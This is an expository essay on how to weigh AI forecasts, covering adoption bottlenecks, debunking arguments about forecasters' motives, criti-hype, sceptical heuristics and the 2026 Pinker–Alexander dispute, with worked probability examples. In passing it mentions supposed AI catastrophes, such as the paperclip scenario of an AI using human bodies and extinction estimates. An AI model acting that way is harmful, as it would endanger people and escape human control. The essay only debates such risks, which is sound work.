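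One reply is that sufficiently capable AI would fit into firms as they are. Factories had to rearrange their machines to benefit from electric motors, but an AI that could use email, attend online meetings and learn a firm's habits could take over a job without anyone redesigning the job first. Firms already know how to hire people, and most new employees become useful within months. This is a good reply for office work only if AI becomes reliable enough for managers to trust it as they would an employee. It applies much less to jobs where the law requires a qualified person to take responsibility.

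New firms could also spread AI faster than old ones adopt it. A company that starts with AI has no old procedures to replace, and if its costs are much lower, its competitors will have to change or lose their customers. This can happen quickly in software, but it takes longer where new firms need licences, buildings or years of safety records.

*AI 2027* offers a different reply, that an intelligence explosion could begin before AI spreads at all. In its scenario, only the laboratories that make AI need to adopt it quickly, and they have strong reasons to. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms wouldn't delay the first superintelligence, so evidence about adoption across the economy counts for little against this forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that AI research also needs experiments and feedback from the outside world, which returns us to Thorstad's bottlenecks.

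In a joint article with members of the *AI 2027* team in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that "strong AGI", roughly a system that matches people across the board, would not be a normal technology if somebody developed and deployed it in the near future. The *AI 2027* team members accepted that AI would remain a normal technology until that happened. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether strong AGI is coming soon, although they also differ about how it could develop.

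A reader can split a forecast into conditional probabilities to find out which evidence to look for next. Suppose someone gives strong AGI by 2035 a 20 per cent chance. They think AI has an 80 per cent chance of transforming the economy by 2045 if strong AGI arrives by 2035, and a 5 per cent chance if it doesn't. Their overall probability of transformation by 2045 is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 20 per cent. If they come to believe that institutions would slow even strong AGI, and cut the 80 per cent to 40, the overall probability falls to 12 per cent. If they instead raise the chance of strong AGI by 2035 to 60 per cent, it rises to 50 per cent. This person would learn more from evidence about when strong AGI will arrive than from more evidence about how slowly offices adopt chatbots.

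## Does explaining why people believe a forecast count against it?

Some critics of AI forecasts discuss the forecaster more than the argument. They suggest that people expect AGI soon because they miss religion, have something to sell, spend their time with others who expect it, or are afraid of dying. Some forecasters reply that sceptics are protecting their careers or can't face what is coming. These explanations may be true, but a plausible motive isn't enough to discredit a belief.

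### The form of a debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unjustified because what caused it has nothing to do with whether it is true. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out two premises for such an argument. The first is that some process explains why a person holds the belief, and the second is that this process is "off track", meaning that it doesn't track the truth.

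Suppose someone believes that AGI will arrive by 2035 because of a coin toss. Once they remember this, they should stop believing it on that basis, because the result of the toss had nothing to do with when AGI will arrive. But the toss isn't evidence against AGI arriving by 2035 either. Their credence should be whatever their other information supports, which could be 5 per cent or 80 per cent.

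The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. Kahane's example is the suggestion that Karl Marx got his ideas about alienation from a painful skin disease. Even if he did, anyone who wants to reject those ideas has to find fault with the reasons Marx gave. A debunking argument makes the narrower claim that a particular person's belief is unjustified. It works only if the belief was caused by something unrelated to whether it is true, in a way that prevented good reasons from playing a part.

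Every belief has a cause, and many causes are also good reasons. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing a friend's baby is a boy because you remember that his name is Owen. An irrelevant cause somewhere in a person's history also isn't enough to discredit a belief. Einstein might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity if he had had more musical talent, but Kahane points out that this casts no doubt on his belief.

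People can also start with an irrelevant motive and later find good reasons for what they believe. Someone might take up AI forecasting at 20 because they fear death, but at 40 hold their forecast because of measurements they have checked. The fear would then explain their interest in the subject but not their present belief. It would be more worrying if the fear also determined which measurements they trusted.

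Kahane was writing about moral beliefs, where people eventually run out of reasons and have to rely on intuition. Debunking arguments are strongest there, because discrediting the intuition may leave nothing to support the belief. Most AI forecasts have published arguments that we can examine directly. But forecasters also rely on judgment where the data are inconclusive, as with the shape of the growth curve in the *AI 2027* model. A motive could easily affect that judgment.

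### Possible error and probable error

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers tended to accept a distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is, while Harvard-trained philosophers tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed that he might accept the distinction only because he had gone to Oxford.

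White argues that cases like this worry us only because they involve disagreement. Vavova replies that an influence can be worrying even when everyone agrees, for example if a dictator has brainwashed the whole population. In her view, we should revise a belief to the extent that we have good independent reason to think we are mistaken. "Independent" means that we can't use the belief itself, or the arguments that led us to it, to show that we got it right.

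She imagines an experiment in which you read some data and become convinced that pets help chronically ill elderly patients. The experimenters then tell you that they showed half the participants hidden images that made them read the data this way, but they won't say which half you were in. You can't reassure yourself by remembering how convincing the data were. Like anyone, the experimenters might also have been influenced without knowing it, but they have no particular reason to think so.

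Anyone's hopes might affect their forecasts, so a critic has to give a reason to think that error is likely in the particular case. Vavova rejects the stricter rule that people must independently establish their own reliability, because it would lead to doubt about nearly everything.

How far you should revise your belief depends on how likely it is that you were influenced and how strong the influence would be. Suppose all 100 people who saw the hidden images found the data convincing, compared with 50 of the 100 who didn't see them. If you are one of these 200 people, finding the data convincing raises the chance that you saw the images from one-half to two-thirds. If you would be 90 per cent sure of the conclusion knowing you hadn't seen the images, and 50 per cent sure knowing you had and so disregarding the data, a reasonable credence is 1/3 × 90 + 2/3 × 50, or about 63 per cent.

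Someone who works at an AI laboratory may be in a better position than Cohen, who had no reason to think that Oxford was better than Harvard at finding the truth. Like Cohen, the employee may have absorbed colleagues' opinions, but if they have seen results from unreleased models, they have an independent reason to trust their own view over an outsider's.

### Religious hope

In his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci compared the hopes of some AI enthusiasts with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil looked forward to a time when people would leave their frail bodies and live on as minds in machines. Geraci saw the same pattern in apocalyptic religion, where God replaces a corrupt world with a perfect one and gives believers new bodies.

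The resemblance to religious hope is striking, but it only suggests that such hope caused these forecasts. Moravec gave the growth of computing power as the reason for his date, and he could have made the same mistake about hardware without that hope. It would be better evidence if people who long for salvation gave earlier dates than others who have seen the same data.

Religious hope also doesn't explain why some forecasters expect AI to end in disaster, with no paradise afterwards. A critic can answer that apocalyptic writings are full of destruction too. But if hope and dread both count as signs of religion, it is hard to see what kind of forecast would count against the religious explanation.

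Geraci's comparison is most damaging to claims that have little other support. If someone is sure that AI will make people immortal, and their only argument is that a superintelligence could do anything, their belief may well rest on hope rather than evidence. The comparison does much less to weaken a forecast that AI will complete month-long software projects by 2029, because METR would have measured the same time horizons whatever anyone hoped.

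### Living long enough to see it

The wish to escape death is easier to test, because it should affect the dates people choose. In 2007 the technology writer Kevin Kelly proposed that people who look forward to a technology tend to predict that it will arrive just before they are likely to die. He called this the Maes–Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Kurzweil seems to fit. He has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test, a test of humanlike conversation, by 2029, when he will be 81.

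But one example can't establish a law, and Armstrong and Sotala found no evidence for this one in their database of predictions. They assumed that people would live to 80, or to their age when they made the prediction if they were already older. If we count only each person's earliest prediction, 19 people expected human-level AI within their lifetime and 27 expected it later. The spreadsheet mistake that spoiled the comparison between experts and non-experts didn't affect this test, which used only ages and dates.

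For 37 of these people, the analysis also gave the exact gap between the predicted date and the expected year of death. The gaps ranged from 41 years before expected death to 184 years after it. Nine dates fell in the last ten years of the person's expected life, three in the decade before that, and five in the decade after expected death. This small bump is where the law predicts one, but with so few people it could well be due to chance.

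Younger people were more likely to expect AI in their lifetime, but that doesn't support the law either. If a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old both predict AI in 40 years, only the 30-year-old can expect to see it, even though neither has adjusted the date to suit themselves. If people chose dates because they wished to be rescued, older forecasters should predict a shorter wait than younger ones.

The test was small and used predictions made by 2012, so the influence may still affect particular people or today's forecasters. But a critic who wants to use the explanation needs new evidence for it. The explanation also can't account for people who predict that AI will arrive soon and expect it to kill them.

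A forecaster might still notice that their date for AGI falls conveniently in their late seventies. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which an irrelevant influence on a belief is worrying and can be a good reason to investigate further, but doesn't justify giving up the belief. The forecaster could, for example, ask someone much younger to make the estimate from the same evidence and see whether their date differs.

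### Commercial interest

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity in the next decade above 10 per cent, and Geoffrey Hinton called that estimate "not unreasonable". An essay published by Prospect in October complains that journalists did little to question where these claims came from and assumed that people who build a technology must know best. It argues that the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand.

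Sceptics can reasonably ask where a warning comes from, including whether the forecaster is competent to make it. Knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on how society will respond to it, as Hinton's forecast about radiologists showed. But doubts about a forecaster's competence are different from doubts about their motives, and each needs its own evidence.

AI companies gain when investors expect their products to transform the world. We have better evidence of how this incentive might affect forecasts than we do for religious hope, because Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The incentive could explain their error, but so could confidence in their own work. A listener who ignored the leaders and trusted Todd's other AI experts would not have done better, because those experts were too pessimistic.

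The wish to keep a salary can't easily explain why people quit their jobs to issue a warning. Coxon left his job, and the Prospect essay acknowledges that Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. But the essay also suggests that the industry has come to believe its own myth. If so, people could sincerely hold a belief they picked up at work and still hold it after they resign.

Employees may believe a forecast because of their employer's influence, but this is harder to test than the suggestion that they are exaggerating for money. If we say that employees who stay are serving their employer and that those who leave are still influenced by it, then nothing an employee does could count against the explanation. To test it, we would need to know how these employees formed their views and which arguments they had considered.

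The commercial explanation also doesn't cover forecasters who have no product to sell, and it doesn't show how good the products are. A company may exaggerate a test result, but outsiders can often repeat the test. The Prospect essay also argues that companies define AGI by the abilities they can measure and sell, and leave out others such as empathy. That objection doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so someone who defends a forecast of AGI should answer it even if they have never worked for an AI company.

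### Which arguments people hear

Arguments can also mislead when everyone involved is sincere. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere explains why he distrusts very high estimates of the danger from AI, such as an 80 per cent chance of doom by 2070. He argues that a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing arguments about AGI, while no community had put the same effort into counterarguments. A fair-minded newcomer would probably find the first side better argued whether or not it was right.

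He quotes a member of his forecasting group, Samotsvety, who compares AI risk with Christian theology. Far more people defend Christianity full-time than attack it, and many of the defenders sincerely think they have answered every objection. People who find the case for AI risk absurd usually work on something else. Their first objections may be weak, but we don't know how strong they would be after years of work.

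This effect could be large. Suppose 1,000 people read the case for AI risk and 100 find it convincing. If 20 of those 100 go on to work on the subject, and only nine of the other 900 do, then 20 of the 29 specialists, or 69 per cent, believe it, compared with 10 per cent of the original readers. Kahane mentions a similar suspicion about philosophers, who mostly agree that a famous thought experiment refutes the view that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates aren't convinced, but few of those become philosophers.

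Selection of this kind explains why a group agrees, but not why any one member believes what they do. All 20 convinced specialists may have good reasons for their belief. Selection mainly weakens their agreement as evidence for everyone else, and the claim that anyone who studies the arguments can see which side has the better case.

Sempere's evidence about why people believe these forecasts comes largely from his own social circle, and he admits that he may be responding to views from 2016 to 2019 that nobody still holds. He noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area often became more worried about AI. He suspects social pressure, since separating people from their usual surroundings can spread false beliefs as easily as true ones. But they may also have met researchers who knew more than they did, and we can't tell from his observation which mattered more.

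Someone in the Samotsvety discussion also replied that a one-sided supply of arguments doesn't make a view wrong. Defenders of evolution, who were right, once compiled long lists of answers to creationists. Sempere remained fairly worried, giving about a 40 per cent chance that advanced power-seeking AI would be possible and affordable to build by 2070, and about a 10 per cent chance of doom.

The available arguments have become less one-sided since 2023. Thorstad, titotal, and Narayanan and Kapoor have all argued in detail against particular forecasts, and the AI Futures Project paid some of its critics. A reader who relies on Sempere's argument today should check whether the objections that were missing then have since been made.

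### The same argument against sceptics

Kahane points out that debunking arguments can apply to both sides of a dispute. Sceptics have motives too. A professional who has spent thirty years learning to translate may not want to believe that a program can do it as well. Others may take comfort in thinking that their savings and their children's education will matter as much as they expected. These explanations are as plausible as the ones about forecasters, and anyone who uses them needs the same kind of evidence.

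Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticising neural networks, so admitting that they can lead to AGI would damage it. That is a reason to check his claims carefully. But it doesn't weaken his point that time horizons are much shorter at an 80 per cent success rate than at 50 per cent, because anyone can check that against METR's published figures.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that works on an alternative to language models, so he gains financially if investors think language models are a dead end. But he was already making this argument years earlier, when he worked for Meta and Meta was building language models. His stake in the company therefore can't have caused the belief, although it could make him slower to give it up. The same is true of Amodei, who expected larger models to keep improving before he co-founded Anthropic. LeCun is also trying to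 build human-level AI, so his doubts about language models can hardly come from a wish that nobody will build it.

An investor who has bet against AI companies has a similar conflict of interest. If they placed the bet because they already expected slow progress, the bet shows that they were sincere. It also gives them a reason to forecast accurately in private, but in public they may want to persuade other people to sell.

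Dislike of the industry may also influence what people believe. The Prospect essay objects to the industry's attitude to copyright, privacy and jobs, and someone angry about these may be too ready to believe that its technology will fail. A reader could ask where the essay's views come from, just as the essay asks where Coxon's come from. But neither inquiry would tell us whether the essay's criticism of the usual definitions of AGI is right.

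Sceptics also choose whom they listen to. People who consider AGI forecasts ridiculous may hear about them mostly from colleagues who mock them, and so never meet the best arguments for them. Sempere described the same problem among people who accept such forecasts.

### What a known incentive should change

Ballantyne (2015) observes in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* that most of what we believe comes from other people. We can't check everything they tell us, so it matters how much less we should trust someone who has an incentive to make a claim. We can work this out with a likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the person would be to make the claim if it were true with how likely they would be to make it if it were false.

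Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2035, and then an expert says it will arrive by then. The next table uses invented figures for three experts who are equally knowledgeable but have different incentives.

| Expert's incentive to predict AGI by 2035 | Chance of predicting it if it is coming | Chance of predicting it if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new credence |
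|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| Moderate | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Overwhelming | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |

Even an overwhelming incentive to predict AGI only returns the listener to 20 per cent, their credence before hearing the forecast. Someone who becomes *less* confident after hearing a company founder predict AGI, simply because founders always say that, has made a mistake. They could reasonably lower their credence only if founders were more likely to make the prediction when it was false than when it was true.

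An incentive matters much less when someone speaks against it. An expert with a moderate incentive would say that AGI will *not* arrive by 2035 40 per cent of the time if it wasn't coming by then, and only 10 per cent of the time if it was. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4 to 1 against arrival, and hearing this should lower the listener's credence from 20 per cent to about 6. For the same reason, we should pay particular attention when a well-known sceptic concedes that AI has done something impressive.

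Opposing incentives cancel only if they weaken each side's testimony equally. If the founder's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of AGI by 2035, and a sceptic's denial has a ratio of 1.5 against it, the listener should stay at 20 per cent, not move to 50 per cent because the two sides seem equally biased. If the sceptic has less to gain and the denial has a ratio of 3 against, the combined ratio is 2 to 1 against and the listener's credence falls to 11 per cent.

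Debunking arguments against two opposing views don't cancel out when one view has more independent evidence. If we set aside everything that founders and professional critics say about AI, we still have measurements of what models can do, which mostly support people who expected rapid progress. We also have figures for growth and employment, which so far give little support to anyone who promised quick economic effects.

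A shared incentive, like a shared source, also makes several people's testimony less independent. If ten founders need to raise money from the same investors, most of them would probably make the same prediction whether or not it was true, so hearing it from the tenth should hardly change a listener's mind.

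## When is scepticism itself credulous?

Scepticism can be credulous when it rests on an unexamined belief rather than on an examination of the forecast. This charge takes four forms. A sceptic may have believed a company's account of how powerful its product is, may be relying on a forecast of their own that they never defend, may doubt whatever the people around them doubt, or may simply reject every forecast. One of these charges can be true of a sceptic when the others are not, so an accuser has to say which they mean.

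### Believing the sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay called "You're Doing It Wrong". Critics produce criti-hype when they accept a promoter's claim that a technology will change everything and argue only that the change will be for the worse. Like the promoter, they haven't checked whether the technology works.

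Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the idea to a joke by the writer Cory Doctorow about the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps "flogging to investors". Meta gains if investors think its technology is amazingly good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta can control people's minds is repeating the same claim. If the advertising works much less well than Meta suggests, the critic has frightened readers about a power that doesn't exist and helped Meta's share price.

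Criti-hype also affects what critics study. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* describes a 2024 follow-up in which Vinsel complained that researchers who publicly condemn the harm done by technology often then study "emerging" inventions. Hardly anybody uses these yet, so they can't be causing the harm.

The people Vinsel criticises think of themselves as sceptics because they distrust the company, but they accept its claims about what its technology can do. Other critics have since used his idea against warnings about AI. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies it to predictions of human extinction, in an interview with Vinsel. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that boosters and doomers differ less than people suppose, since both "proclaim the technology's awesome power". The technology critic Paris Marx takes a similar view of the warnings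 of September 2026 in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*.

A critic accused of criti-hype can reply that two people may believe the same thing for different reasons. An arms manufacturer and a peace campaigner may both say that a missile hits its target nine times out of ten. The campaigner is credulous if they got the figure from the manufacturer's brochure, but not if they got it from independent trials.

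In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no ties to a company. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This result makes it hard to treat the warnings as mere advertising. But it doesn't show that the academics had checked the companies' claims, and they may have formed an exaggerated picture of AI from the same news as everybody else.

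Measurements by outsiders are a better defence. Someone who worries that AI will soon cure all disease and make doctors obsolete because a chief executive said so is probably repeating a press release, but someone who worries about AI agents because METR has measured how long a task they can complete is not.

People can also use the word "criti-hype" to avoid looking at the evidence. If they call a warning hype whenever it makes a product sound powerful, they will dismiss even true warnings about powerful products.

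### The forecast a sceptic doesn't mention

Someone who doubts that AI will transform the economy by 2045 usually has another expectation, most often that the economy will go on much as before. That expectation is also a forecast, and the sceptic may never have defended it.

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that both sides of the AI debate depend on beliefs about history that technical expertise can't supply. Anyone with a position has to answer three questions, knowingly or not. Is a non-biological intelligence possible, and could we recognise one? How far ahead can we sensibly predict technology? Will innovation accelerate, continue steadily or stall?

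Enthusiasts have answered the last question badly for over a century. In 1904, the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and generalised this into a "Law of Acceleration". He later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

Sceptics have trusted their own curves just as much. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, argues that growth under competition always follows an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72 per cent of the population, though he presented this as a rough idea rather than a scientific prediction. Fisher and Severini put the current American figure at about 92 per cent. Internet use had to level off somewhere, because it can't exceed 100 per cent, but Modis still couldn't tell where from the early part of the curve. Predicting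 where AI's abilities will level off is much harder, since nobody knows the maximum.

Predicting that things will go on as before can be less modest than it sounds, because a good deal may have to happen to keep them that way. Fisher and Severini describe steady progress as a balance in which innovations arrive just fast enough to overcome new bottlenecks. They also cite an estimate that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years. If that continues, keeping growth at its present rate for 40 years will take more than eight times as much research effort. A sceptic who expects steady growth should be able to say who will do all that research, and if they expect growth to fade instead, they are predicting a change.

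Sceptics of AI risk can make undefended forecasts, just as the roboticists and chip makers in the AI debate do. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Mounk interviews Kaplan, a Stanford lecturer who thinks we may already have something like AGI. Kaplan nevertheless puts the risk of extinction by AI in the same category as aliens landing tomorrow, and calls it a made-up risk that comes mainly from science fiction.

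The comparison with aliens can't support the low probability by itself. We don't expect aliens tomorrow because nobody has ever found any sign of them, whereas Kaplan agrees that capable AI exists, so he needs a reason to think it won't become dangerous. He could offer several, such as that people will keep control of it, but each is a claim about the future that he would have to defend.

A sceptic accused of relying on an unstated forecast has two good replies. The first is that continuity is often a reasonable default. Nobody needs a theory of economic growth to predict that next year's economy will look much like this year's. This reply is weaker over longer periods, because small changes add up and rare events have more time to happen.

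Sceptics can also reply by refusing to forecast beyond a certain date. Acemoglu limited his analysis of AI's economic effects to the next ten years, and the philosopher Margaret Boden was sceptical of all long-range technological prediction. Neither position assumes that 2060 will resemble today, so people who cite Acemoglu's ten-year estimate as a reason to expect little change by 2060 are adding an assumption he didn't make.

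Fisher and Severini conclude that people who expect a transformation bear the heavier burden, because they must defend all of the following: the possibility of machine intelligence, the constancy of history and continued exponential progress. This is fair to someone who calls the transformation inevitable, but it asks too much of someone who gives AGI a 20 per cent chance by 2035. That person only has to think that some route to AGI is reasonably likely, and the route needn't involve exponential progress, since slower progress could reach the same point later.

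Sceptics do catch forecasters hiding an assumption, however. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts instead. About 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters, and many may have already accepted the arguments he was trying to avoid.

### Doubting what everyone around you doubts

In a 2010 essay, "Undiscriminating Skepticism", Yudkowsky warned readers not to admire people simply for rejecting astrology and creationism. Nearly all educated people reject both, so doing so takes no skill and loses nobody any friends. One person who rejects them may have studied the evidence, while another may reject anything that sounds like what foolish people believe. We can only tell the two apart by how they judge claims on which their group is wrong or has no settled opinion. A geologist who dismissed every strange idea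 in 1930 would have been right about astrology but wrong about continental drift.

Which opinion is easiest to hold depends on where someone works. Fisher and Severini quote the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who observed in 2007 that the vast majority of academic and industrial AI researchers were deeply sceptical of optimism like Kurzweil's. A student who shared their scepticism would have fitted in whether or not they had thought about it. In parts of San Francisco today, a student would fit in better by expecting AGI in three years.

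In "Beware Isolated Demands for Rigor" (2014), Alexander described the related fault of applying a very strict standard only where it suits you. Suppose a man takes someone's ox and defends himself with the ancient philosophical argument that everything is always changing, so this isn't the same ox the owner bought. The argument is quite hard to answer. But if the man expects to still own his house when he gets home, he doesn't believe the argument himself.

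METR has measured growing time horizons in its work on programming, and has also run a trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. A sceptic would be credulous to dismiss the time horizons because the tasks differ from ordinary work, then quote the trial without asking whether its programmers and projects were typical. An enthusiast can make the opposite mistake by questioning the trial but not the time horizons.

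In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the company Mechanize answered critics who say that their work will destroy the world. The three complained that these critics had no standard argument or agreed text to respond to. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum disputed their standard of evidence, objecting that they would accept only empirical evidence.

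Both complaints have some force. Barnett and his colleagues are right to want something definite, because a view that changes with each person who holds it is hard to test. But nobody can observe the effects of a superintelligence before one exists, so anyone who accepts only observations must reject every warning and every promise about it, true or false. If Barnett and his colleagues expect automation to bring enormous benefits, they should ask what observations support that expectation and how events could prove it wrong.

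Unequal standards can be fair, since a claim with a lower prior needs stronger evidence. A strict demand for evidence is isolated only if the sceptic wouldn't make it of an equally improbable claim they liked. A doubt someone picked up from their friends may still be correct, as the astrology example shows.

### Always saying no

Alexander returned to the subject in 2022 with "Heuristics That Almost Always Work". One of his examples is a security guard who dismisses every noise as the wind and stays in his chair. The guard is right nearly every night, but he is useless because he would also ignore the rare intruder he was hired to catch.

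Suppose 100 people each make a surprising claim about technology, and one claim is true. One sceptic rejects all 100. Another examines them, rejects 95 and takes five seriously, including the true one. The table counts those five as "yes" verdicts.

| | Always says no | Examines each claim |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 99 | 96 |
| True claims found | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Chance that a claim is true after a "no" | 1% | 0% |
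| Chance that a claim is true after a "yes" | never says yes | 20% |

The sceptic who always says no has the better record if we only count correct verdicts, but those verdicts give us no information about whether a particular claim is true. Someone who knows that one claim in 100 is true already gives each claim a 1 per cent chance, and has no reason to change that after hearing this sceptic say no. The likelihood ratio is 1, because the sceptic would have said no whether or not the claim was true. Asking 20 such sceptics makes no difference, although their unanimous verdict would probably make most listeners feel more certain.

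Brier scores, where lower is better, hardly show the problem with dismissing every claim, because when events are rare, many correct denials can hide the only mistake that mattered. Suppose one of 100 claims comes true. A sceptic who gives every claim a zero chance scores 0.0100, and someone who gives each a 1 per cent chance scores 0.0099. Someone who examines the claims and gives five of them, including the true one, a 20 per cent chance and the rest zero scores 0.0080.

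Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) acknowledges that each prediction of technological catastrophe has its own reasoning, which we should judge separately from how earlier predictions turned out. Dismissing such predictions is still tempting, because for decades people have predicted that technology would destroy civilisation, through nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation or global warming, and civilisation is still here.

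This record also calls for caution because, if one of the predictions of total destruction had come true, nobody would be around to count it. Our survival so far is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, at least about disasters that kill everyone. The record is better evidence against forecasts of lesser disasters, such as worldwide famine, because people would have survived to record them.

Someone who rejects every such claim can answer that this rule is usually right. Few people have time to examine 100 claims, and someone who says "most things like this turn out to be false, so I'm going to ignore it" is being honest about why they dismiss it. They go wrong when they present the rule as an assessment of the claim itself, or let a newspaper quote them as an expert who has looked into it.

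The rule also works only for a class of claims that are nearly always false. Ordinary predictions about AI aren't such a class. A little over half of the State of AI Report's predictions for 2018 to 2024 came true, so someone who rejected them all would have been wrong more often than right.

### Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker had expressed doubts about AI catastrophe in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* and had recently written about it on social media. Alexander told him he had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous".

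In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) turned down the debate. He said that formal debates reduce a complicated issue to two sides and reward clever put-downs, and that he would expect rationalists to bet on verifiable predictions. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", including the well-known one in which an AI told to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material.

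Alexander replied at length soon afterwards. He agreed that debates are a bad way to find the truth, and said he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing on the subject was dishonourable. Among other things, he accused Pinker of spreading the idea that people fear AI because they are male or live unconventionally. Pinker said this accusation puzzled him. Whoever is right, the dispute concerns the two men's motives and manners and makes neither man's arguments stronger or weaker.

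Pinker's first argument is that people who fear superintelligence mistake intelligence for a single quantity of power, which rises from animals to people to machines and ends in something that knows everything. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it must learn about the world through observation and experiment rather than by thinking alone.

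He had developed this argument in a 2023 email exchange that Hanania published as *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*. Psychologists find that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and they call the common factor *g*. Pinker defends *g* as a way to compare people but considers it irrelevant to AI. He compared it to a car magazine's ratings. A magazine can give each car an overall rating because cars with powerful engines also tend to have good sound systems. But the rating doesn't explain how an engine works, he said, and nobody can build a "supervehicle" by imagining a higher rating.

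Alexander answered that he doesn't need a theory of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, and later models will be more intelligent still. If this continues, they will eventually surpass people. He also thinks a common factor exists outside our species. Researchers have found one in rats and primates, and one study he cites found that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering.

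That 80 per cent is good evidence against the idea that AI's abilities are unrelated, but it doesn't fully answer the comparison with cars. Pinker could accept that the better models are better at almost everything and still ask what makes the score go up. Alexander can reply, as a car magazine could not, that AI companies have a method. They use larger models and more data, and the scores have risen for years. Judging how long this method will keep working requires evidence, not a definition of "intelligence".

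Alexander also made his point with a satirical paper from 2017. "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines" is a mock proof that no machine could ever be larger than a person. Ben Garfinkel and colleagues argued in it that size isn't one quantity, since some people are tall and thin while others are short and fat, so it is naive to call one thing "bigger" than another. Alexander answers that a cruise ship is bigger than a person, because a word that is unclear in close cases can still be clear in extreme ones.

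The satire refutes the claim that "more intelligent than people" has no meaning, but it isn't evidence that such a machine is coming soon, or at all. We readily call a cruise ship bigger than a person because it is longer, heavier and more spacious. Today's AI systems, by contrast, are better than people at some things and worse at others, as Alexander himself says. He expects them to keep improving until they surpass people even at their weakest tasks, which is a forecast like any other.

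### What Pinker had said before

Pinker's own earlier remarks are the most awkward evidence Alexander cites against him. By Alexander's account, Pinker began doubting in 2019, at the time of GPT-2, that AI would get much more intelligent. In 2022 both took part in a discussion of GPT-3, which failed at sums such as adding one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, while Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

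The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took part in the 2022 discussion, described it similarly at the time. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, he wrote that Pinker, Marcus and others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

Pinker has admitted part of this. In an open letter, he conceded that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and hadn't expected AI companies to release products so recklessly, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* ("Harvard psychologist: playing up AI doomsday doesn't help with the risks"). He finds it ironic that many people driving the AI race come from the community that had long warned about it. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent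 oversight, accountability and human control.

Alexander concludes that nobody has a convincing reason to expect AI progress to stop at any particular point, including just before human level. This is a strong reply to anyone who says progress will stop here, as people said of GPT-3. But it doesn't prove that progress will continue past human level. If we don't know where progress will level off, we should give some probability to each possibility, including those Pinker would prefer.

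The earlier remarks damage Pinker's case less than they might seem to, because he has more than one argument. The models' blunders were a reason to doubt that AI would become highly capable, and that reason has mostly gone. But he also thinks doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. A very capable machine might not want to rule anyone, so better arithmetic could not refute this argument. Alexander would have to answer it with evidence about what AI systems try to do.

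Alexander's case also has a gap. He puts the probability of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. The observation that each model is better than the last supports one step towards that figure, the arrival of machines more capable than people, but it is not evidence of how likely those machines are to kill us.

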